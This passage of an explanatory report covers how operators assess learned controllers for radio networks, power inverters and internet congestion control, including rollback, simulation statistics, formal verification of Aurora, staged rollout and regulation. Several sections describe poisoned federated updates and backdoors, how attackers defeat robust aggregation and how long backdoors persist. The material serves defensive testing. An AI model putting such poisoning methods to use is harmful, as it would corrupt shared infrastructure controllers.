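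More experience doesn't reduce errors caused by a badly chosen reward, a software bug or a poisoned update. These errors stay at σ and add up to 50σ. An operator therefore has to find out why the stations make mistakes before deciding how much they should share.

Base stations can also end up with the same policy without federated training. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), the cost of training is driving a growing market in ready-made xApp policies from outside suppliers and open repositories. Two operators could buy the same policy without knowing it. The vote among several policies doesn't restore diversity if every station runs the same five, because they all still make the same choice in the same situation.

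### How much to share

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) notes that giving agents different policies can improve exploration and robustness, but that the agents share fewer parameters and need more experience. A new rural station with few users may take months to learn behaviour that a shared policy could provide on its first day.

However, one policy may be unable to handle every site. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared a single policy with a set of specialists on tasks made up of several phases. The single policy got worse as the number of phases grew, while the specialists did not. A larger neural network did not close the gap, and one with eight layers did worse than one with six. Task phases differ from base stations, but the result gives operators reason not to assume that a bigger model will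 let one policy serve both a city-centre mast and a rural one.

*AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) points out that training a shared policy across sites helps it generalise only if conditions at those sites differ in meaningful ways. Training on fifty similar suburban cells may reduce random error without preparing the policy for a stadium.

Some methods fall between one policy for all fifty stations and a separate policy for each. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that measures how much agents differ, lets similar ones share parameters, and revises the groups during training. With personalised policies, stations share most of the neural network but each trains the last part on its own data. A fault in the shared part would still reach every station. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, lists personalised policies among the features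 that federated control of radio networks should support.

Five groups of ten look like a sensible starting point, since each station still learns from nine others and a common error adds up to at most 22σ. But grouping stations by similarity is likely to put neighbours in the same group, because their surroundings are often similar, and they would then make the same mistakes where their signals overlap. Spreading two or three policies across each district would avoid this, but the stations in each group would have less in common.

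### Going back to an earlier version

If a shared policy turns out to be bad, the operator needs to restore an earlier one, which is called a rollback. This requires a numbered copy of every version, with a record of the version it came from, the stations that contributed, the reward and the software in use. The copies need little storage. A policy with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes, so 1,000 versions take up about 4 gigabytes.

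Choosing which earlier version of the shared policy to restore is harder when a fault builds up gradually. Suppose a faulty station shifts one parameter by 0.002 in each round, and the operator notices after 200 rounds, when the shift has reached 0.4. Restoring the previous version removes only 0.002 of the shift. To remove all of it, the operator has to restore a version from before the fault began, which also discards 200 rounds of learning from the other stations.

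Subtracting the faulty station's updates to avoid that loss doesn't recreate the policy that the honest stations would have learned without them. The honest stations collected their data while running the shifted policy, so their updates also reflect it. With secure aggregation, the server can't subtract the faulty station's updates at all.

Rolling back the shared policy may not be enough, because stations may also hold stored experience from the bad version and personalised final layers trained to fit it. Unless the operator restores or discards these too, the next rounds of training may bring the fault back. A station that was offline during the rollback may return with the withdrawn version, so the server should reject any update that doesn't start from a version still in use.

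Switching versions can itself disturb the network. If 50 stations change their transmission power at the same moment, interference rises suddenly across the whole area, similar to the 50.2 hertz problem. Changing a few stations at a time avoids this, but the operator then has to test the old and new versions side by side, as with traffic signals.

Releasing new versions gradually makes rollbacks smaller. If only five of the 50 stations run the new version and all make the same error, their errors add up to 5σ. Comparing them with the other stations also helps to distinguish the effects of a bad policy from those of a storm or a public holiday. The comparison stations should be far enough away that interference from the new version doesn't affect them.

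An old version of the policy may no longer suit the network if the operator has since added masts or changed the radio software, so the stations, like the inverters, need a fallback that doesn't use a learned policy, such as a fixed power level for each cell.

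## How a learning network is assessed before deployment

Rollback and fallback limit the damage from a bad policy, but only after the network has run it. An operator can look for faults earlier by working through hazard analysis, tests of single nodes, simulation of the whole population, tests with attackers, formal verification, a trial period in which the program runs without controlling the network, and a staged rollout. These checks are ordered roughly from cheap and harmless to expensive and risky.

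### Hazards on paper and tests of one node

Hazard analysis starts with outcomes the operator can't accept, such as a voltage above the limit or a queue that blocks the next junction, and works backwards to what could cause them. Safety engineers have established methods for analysing a single controller. In one of these, STPA, they take each command and consider what would happen if the controller failed to send it, sent it when it shouldn't, sent it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon.

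In a network, engineers must also consider what would happen if many nodes sent the same command at once, and how neighbouring nodes would react to the result. Fifty nodes form 1,225 pairs, but if there are only four types of node, ten combinations of types cover them all. Four of the ten pair a type with itself, and these are easy to forget. The 50.2 hertz rule was dangerous because of this kind of interaction between devices of the same type. The engineers should also list what the nodes share even when they exchange no data, such as a clock, a software supplier or a weather forecast.

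The analysis produces a list of quantities to measure in later tests, with a limit for each. It doesn't show how likely a failure is, and it covers only connections that somebody knows about or suspects.

Tests of single nodes catch faults that occur without interaction between nodes. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested Orca, a learned program that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the internet. When they added random errors of up to 5% to its delay measurements, Orca sometimes sent far too little data although the network was nearly empty. On another test pattern, it did this for a long time even without added errors. Ordinary measurement noise can be this large, so a test on just one machine exposes a fault that would affect every installation.

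A node that passes when tested alone may still conflict with others. Profiles from such tests, like those in PACIFISTA, mainly help the operator choose which programs to test together.

### Simulating the whole population

The next step is to simulate as many nodes as the finished network will have, since some instabilities appear only at full scale. The simulation should include late messages, broken sensors and the old equipment that will remain in service. It should also include deliberate disturbances, such as a failed link, so that engineers can measure how quickly the network settles. They need to record peaks and swings as well as averages.

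Suppose the simulated network runs for 300 days without a failure. If the true chance of a failure is p per day and the days are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1% per day

If a network runs for 300 simulated days without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% per day, or 3.7 failures a year. A network that fails every 100 days on average would still pass this test one time in twenty. For any long test without failures, the daily bound is about 3 divided by the number of days. To support a claim of less than one failure in ten years, the operator therefore needs about 11,000 failure-free days, or 30 simulated years. A single failure in the 300 days would raise the upper bound to about 1.6% per day.

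The days are often not independent. If engineers simulate ten recorded days 30 times each with different random numbers, they also get 300 days. But if failures depend on the day's weather or traffic, the engineers have tested only ten cases, and the upper bound is 26%. The inverters' detector, for example, caught the coordinated attack in all 27 test runs, but these used only three days of data. The upper bound on the share of attacks it misses would be 10.5% if the runs were independent, but is 63% if only the day matters.

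Simulating fifty base stations for 300 days gives 15,000 station-days of evidence about faults that strike one station at a time, but only 300 days of evidence about oscillations that involve all fifty. Adding more stations to the simulation doesn't increase the days of evidence about network-wide oscillations.

The calculation also assumes that the simulator behaves like the real network. If traffic signals fail only when the lights change after a delay, and the simulator changes them instantly, the signals will pass whether the test covers 300 simulated days or 3 million. Engineers can check whether the simulator reproduces past incidents and repeat the tests in a second simulator. Both checks can still miss a condition that nobody has recorded or modelled, so they do not make the 1% a bound for the real network.

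### Attackers who know the defence

A daily failure rate means little for attacks, because the attacker chooses the day and the conditions. The tester therefore has to act as an attacker who knows the defence and searches for the most harmful behaviour the defence will still accept. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that motivated attackers can get past robust aggregation in this way (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It also says that capping updates and adding noise gives only partial protection and usually reduces accuracy.

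Before the test, the operator should set how many nodes the attacker controls, based on realistic assumptions about the network. The tester can then vary the positions of those nodes and let them behave honestly for long periods.

The test also has to continue after the attack stops, because a test that ends with the last poisoned update would not show how long a backdoor lasts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most backdoors fade if the compromised nodes don't take part regularly, but a backdoor lasts longer in parameters that the model rarely uses.

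Adversarial testing can prove that a system has a weakness but can't rule one out, because a failed attack shows only that a particular attacker failed with the resources available. The filter for shared policies, for example, passed its designers' tests but later lost most of its score under a new attack. The fallback controller needs the same tests, even if it contains no learning. *CCLab* (2026) applies adversarial testing to both learned and conventional congestion controllers.

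### Proofs about one congestion controller

Formal verification covers every input in a defined range, including inputs that no tester would think of. Congestion control is a good example because its learned controllers are small enough to verify. Each computer that sends data over the internet has to decide how fast to send. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, and sending too fast makes data queue up or get lost.

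*Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced Aurora, a neural network that learns by trial and reward how fast to send data. Its input is three measurements for each of its last ten decisions: whether delay is rising, how far delay is above its minimum, and how much faster data leave the sender than they arrive. It outputs a single number that raises or lowers the sending rate.

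*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) examined a version with 48 neurons between input and output. In the following table, excellent conditions mean low delay and no data loss, and poor conditions mean high delay and heavy data loss.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate | Proved | A few seconds |
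| If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate | Proved | About 4.5 hours |
| If conditions are excellent, Aurora never lowers its rate at the next step | False | Already disproved in earlier work |

An "eventually" property is hard to check directly because a connection can run indefinitely, so Amir and colleagues used a method called k-induction. A controller that permanently stopped raising its rate would have to make two decisions in a row without raising it, then three, and so on. The verification software searched all possible inputs under excellent conditions for two such decisions in a row and found none. Aurora therefore raises its rate at least once in every two decisions while conditions stay excellent. For poor conditions, the software had to search sequences of five decisions, so the proof took much longer.

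One property was false, because Aurora can sometimes lower its rate under excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues computed a limit on how large this mistake can be, which took only seconds. An operator can use that limit to decide whether the mistake matters.

Yang and colleagues use verification during training. One of their rules is that the controller must not increase the amount of data in transit while queueing delay is high. Their software takes a range of inputs, calculates a range that is certain to contain every resulting output, and measures how far this output range extends beyond what the rule permits. The training reward falls as this distance grows. In their tests, a controller trained this way had 95th-percentile delays up to 78% lower than Orca's, while using a comparable share of the link. The resulting certificates cover large parts of the input space but not all of it.

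Some attempts at verification also end without an answer. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), whose cases include Aurora, found that using only one verification program would leave a considerable share of questions unresolved. An operator should treat these questions as open rather than count them as passed.

### Why the proofs don't settle fairness or stability

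The proofs about Aurora still hold when other senders join the link, because they cover every sequence of measurements that meets the condition, whatever caused those measurements. But they describe only how one sender reacts to the network, and fairness and stability also depend on how all the senders' reactions change the network.

Aurora changes its sending rate by a percentage. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026) describes a version in which each decision multiplies or divides the rate by at most 1.025. Suppose sender A uses 90 units of a link that carries 100, and sender B uses the other 10. If both react identically to the same conditions, their rates always change by the same factor, so A's rate stays nine times B's. Both senders can still satisfy the two proved properties.

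Many conventional controllers avoid this by raising the rate by a fixed amount and lowering it by a percentage. If both senders repeatedly halve their rates and then add 25 units, rates of 90 and 10 become 70 and 30, then 60 and 40, then 55 and 45. Real Aurora senders won't receive identical measurements, so the ratio between their rates can change, but the proofs don't show that it will move towards equality.

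The proofs also do not establish stability. A sender that repeatedly raises its rate by 2.5% four times and then lowers it by 2.5% once satisfies the property for poor conditions, because it lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions. Yet its rate grows by about 7.7% every five decisions while the network is congested. Aurora may never do this, but ruling it out requires proving another property, which limits the total change over several decisions. Even that would not rule out swings in sending rates when many senders react to the same delayed signal.

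Aurora's training also didn't prepare it to share a network with other senders. It trained with a single sender, receiver and link, as *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) notes. Its designers listed fairness among the remaining challenges and, according to *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), asked whether it could learn to "play well" with other protocols.

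In a report for a university course, Mbrice and Liu used a simplified simulator to test how fairly Aurora shares throughput with other senders. They used Jain's index, which is 1 when all senders get equal shares and 0.5 when one of two senders gets everything. Two Aurora senders averaged 0.90, with 0.67 in the worst run. Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput as a competing sender that used CUBIC, a common conventional method.

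That ratio exaggerates the harm to CUBIC, which lost on average only about 24% of the throughput it had achieved alone. Most of the gap therefore reflects how badly CUBIC performed in this simulator even without competition. The index for two Aurora senders also differs from the result of an earlier study, which Mbrice and Liu say found values below 0.5. The index can't go below 0.5 with two senders, so either their account is wrong or the earlier test had more senders.

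To make Aurora fairer, they retrained one sender with a penalty for taking more than its share from another Aurora sender. This sender took 13 times as much throughput as CUBIC when the two competed, compared with 9.5 times for the original Aurora. A version retrained to be more sensitive to lost data reduced the ratio to 5.2. None of the retrained versions shared throughput with an unmodified Aurora sender as fairly as two unmodified senders did with each other. Each version came from a single training run, so the exact figures may not hold, but a remedy that passes in one mixture of senders still needs testing in others.

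Conditions outside the training range can also reduce fairness. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) tested two competing senders that both used a learned controller called Sage. They shared the link fairly in most tests, but less so when the round-trip delay was 160 to 200 milliseconds, longer than in training.

Verifying many senders together would be much harder. The proof for one sender took 4.5 hours and covered five decisions, which involve 240 hidden neurons. Five decisions by each of 100 senders would involve 24,000, and the software would also need a model of the link. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

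A more practical approach is to combine theory with verification software. Theory can show that a simplified network is stable as long as each program's reaction stays below some limit, as in the two-route example. The software can then check each program separately against that limit. The result still depends on how closely the simplified network matches the real one and on whether the operator knows how many programs will run.

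### Running without control

In shadow mode, the new program receives live measurements and records what it would do, while the existing controller continues to operate the system. This shows whether the program handles missing data, responds in time and stays within its limits. It also shows how often real conditions fall outside the range of the training data.

Shadow mode comes close to a full test for a program that only raises alarms, like the water utilities' detector, because the alarms don't operate any pumps. The operator can count false alarms over several months and replay recordings of past incidents to check whether the program misses any.

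Shadow mode does not show how the network responds to a controller's actions, which is the most important part of assessing a controller. In the two-route network, for example, simultaneous reactions caused permanent swings. If the share on route 1 drifts to 60% in shadow mode, every program proposes to leave the crowded route more often, which seems sensible. The existing rule then brings the share back to 50%, so the swings never start.

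The operator can still add up the proposals. Together, the programs would have reduced the share on route 1 from 60% to 31%, turning a surplus of 10 percentage points into a shortfall of 19. This check takes almost no effort and reveals the overreaction before any program has control. It works for only one step, because the changes would have altered the next measurements. To look further ahead, engineers can start a simulation from the recorded situation.

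### Staged rollout and a tested fallback

A staged rollout gives the program control of a few nodes, then of more. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends a similar progression for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies (seven countries in total), advises operators to begin on dedicated test systems, continue with realistic equipment outside live service, and move to live service only after sufficient testing.

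The position of the first nodes matters as much as their number. Suppose 50 base stations have four neighbours each, and the operator picks five at random for a pilot. On average, the five will include less than one pair of neighbours, so the pilot will provide almost no evidence about how the new programs affect each other. Putting all five in one district tests local interactions better, but it can't reproduce effects that depend on the whole population, such as the load on a link that all 50 stations share or the response of every inverter to the grid's frequency. The operator has to estimate these effects by measuring how strongly the network reacts at each stage and extrapolating.

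If the five stations run for 60 days without a failure, that gives 300 station-days of evidence. The upper bound on the failure rate is again about 1% per station-day, which across 50 stations could mean up to one failure every two days. For failures that involve all five stations at once, there are only 60 days of evidence, so the bound is about 5% per day. The next stage should therefore also be small enough for the operator to handle the failures that the evidence can't yet rule out.

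Before each stage, the operator has to decide which measurements will stop the rollout. Otherwise, the operator may be tempted to explain away a bad result once the project is well under way. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. They also urge caution with programs that control equipment directly, because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

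A fallback needs testing too, first at quiet times and then under load. Even if it works in 20 out of 20 independent drills, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 14%. Regular drills also help staff keep the skills to run equipment manually, which the agencies warn they may lose if they rely on AI.

### When the system keeps learning

All this evidence applies to the version the operator tested. If the program learns every night, each day's version has at most one day of evidence, and one failure-free day leaves an upper bound of 95% on the daily chance of failure. Earlier results remain useful only if the new version behaves like the old one, which the operator has to check.

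Retraining a network can invalidate a proof about its behaviour without visibly changing its average reward. Amir and colleagues trained several Aurora controllers on the same data until they earned about the same reward as the original. Some still failed to slow down when their recent measurements varied by a factor of two or more, and others when the measurements exceeded a certain absolute level.

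Continued learning also gives attackers more time. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-detection service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers submitted harmful examples after the system's release, relying on it to keep learning from new data. Microsoft withdrew Tay less than 24 hours after it went online.

The simplest way to prevent untested changes in a learning program is to freeze it after approval and test each new version before releasing it. If the program has to keep learning, the operator can limit how far its actions differ from the approved version's in a fixed set of recorded situations. Each update has to be compared with the approved version rather than the previous one, because small changes accumulate: fifty successive increases of 1% compound to 64%.

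Limits on each node don't guarantee a safe network. In the two-route example with identical routes, the network is stable as long as the combined reaction strength is below 8. If that strength starts at 7.5 and every program becomes 10% more reactive, it rises to 8.25 and the swings begin, even though each program has stayed within a 10% limit. The operator therefore also needs a limit for the whole network, based on how quickly disturbances die out.

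Some events should trigger new tests even if no program has changed. These include a higher share of nodes running the program, a new type of neighbour, a software update from another supplier, measurements outside the tested range, and safety guards that step in more often. After a small change, repeating the tests most likely to fail may be enough, but a change in how strongly the nodes react calls for a new simulation of the whole population.

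### What laws, guidance and standards require

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure. A program that only improves throughput may therefore not count as high-risk, even if it could disturb other programs. For critical infrastructure, suppliers carry out the required assessment themselves, without an outside body.

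These duties don't apply yet, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act to delay them. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months and lists 11 changes in total. The description here follows the Act's 2024 text, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the later changes.

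The table separates rules about a single system from rules about interaction.

| Text | Single system | Interaction between systems |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) | Accuracy, robustness, feedback loops and poisoning | Documentation of links to other AI systems; resilience to errors that arise from interaction; analysis of interaction after release, where relevant |
| CISA and partners (voluntary) | Staged tests, monitoring and fallback | A warning about cascading failures, but no specific test |
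| Vassilev and colleagues at NIST (voluntary) | Attacks on a model and its data | Poisoned updates in federated learning, but not a shared physical environment |
| 3GPP Releases 18 and 19 (telecom standards) | Checks of a model's accuracy in use | Coordination of federated training and authorisation of the server, but not conflicting actions |
| O-RAN Alliance specifications (telecom) | Training and validation before release | Three classes of conflict between control programs |
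| German retrofit ordinance of 2012 (binding) | Settings for each inverter | Different cut-off frequencies spread across each control zone |

The Act requires suppliers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This rule fits a detector that trains on its own errors. It might also cover a loop that runs through a neighbour's controller, but the Act doesn't mention that case. Suppliers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, which is the manipulation of training data or pre-trained components.

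Change limits also matter legally under the Act. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change doesn't count as substantial if the supplier planned and documented it in the first assessment. A supplier can therefore define in advance how far a program may learn. However, the two-route example shows that such a plan may be safe for one program but not for a thousand copies of it.

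The Act's most direct rule on interaction applies only after release, when the supplier must monitor the system and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. A company that sells one radio control program may know little about the other programs on the same mast, so it would need the operator's data to analyse their interactions properly.

The NIST taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, including most of the coordination failures described in earlier sections. The guidance from CISA and its partners warns about cascading failures in one entry in a table of risks, which attributes the danger to closer links between actions but doesn't explain how to test for it. The agencies do advise operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, which is a good start for a hazard analysis. They also advise operators to obtain control over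 when AI features are active, which makes a fallback easier to arrange.

The agencies point out that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial control. They refer operators to several documents from the European standards body ETSI on the security of AI models, systems and data supply. In telecoms, the O-RAN Alliance comes closest to addressing the problem because it names the ways programs can conflict, but this doesn't settle how much conflict is acceptable or who must test a new combination.

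The German ordinance is the only text in the table that prescribes how a large group of devices must differ from one another. A similar rule for inverters with learned control would be harder to write, because their thresholds aren't known in advance.

Responsibility for AI risk is unclear even within companies. At a workshop described in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), one participant called this risk a "hot potato" that executives pass around. The workshop also found that companies lacked established channels for sharing information about AI incidents. When several suppliers' programs run on one network, the operator can partly settle responsibility with contracts that name who tests each new combination, who pays for the testing and who may switch a program off.
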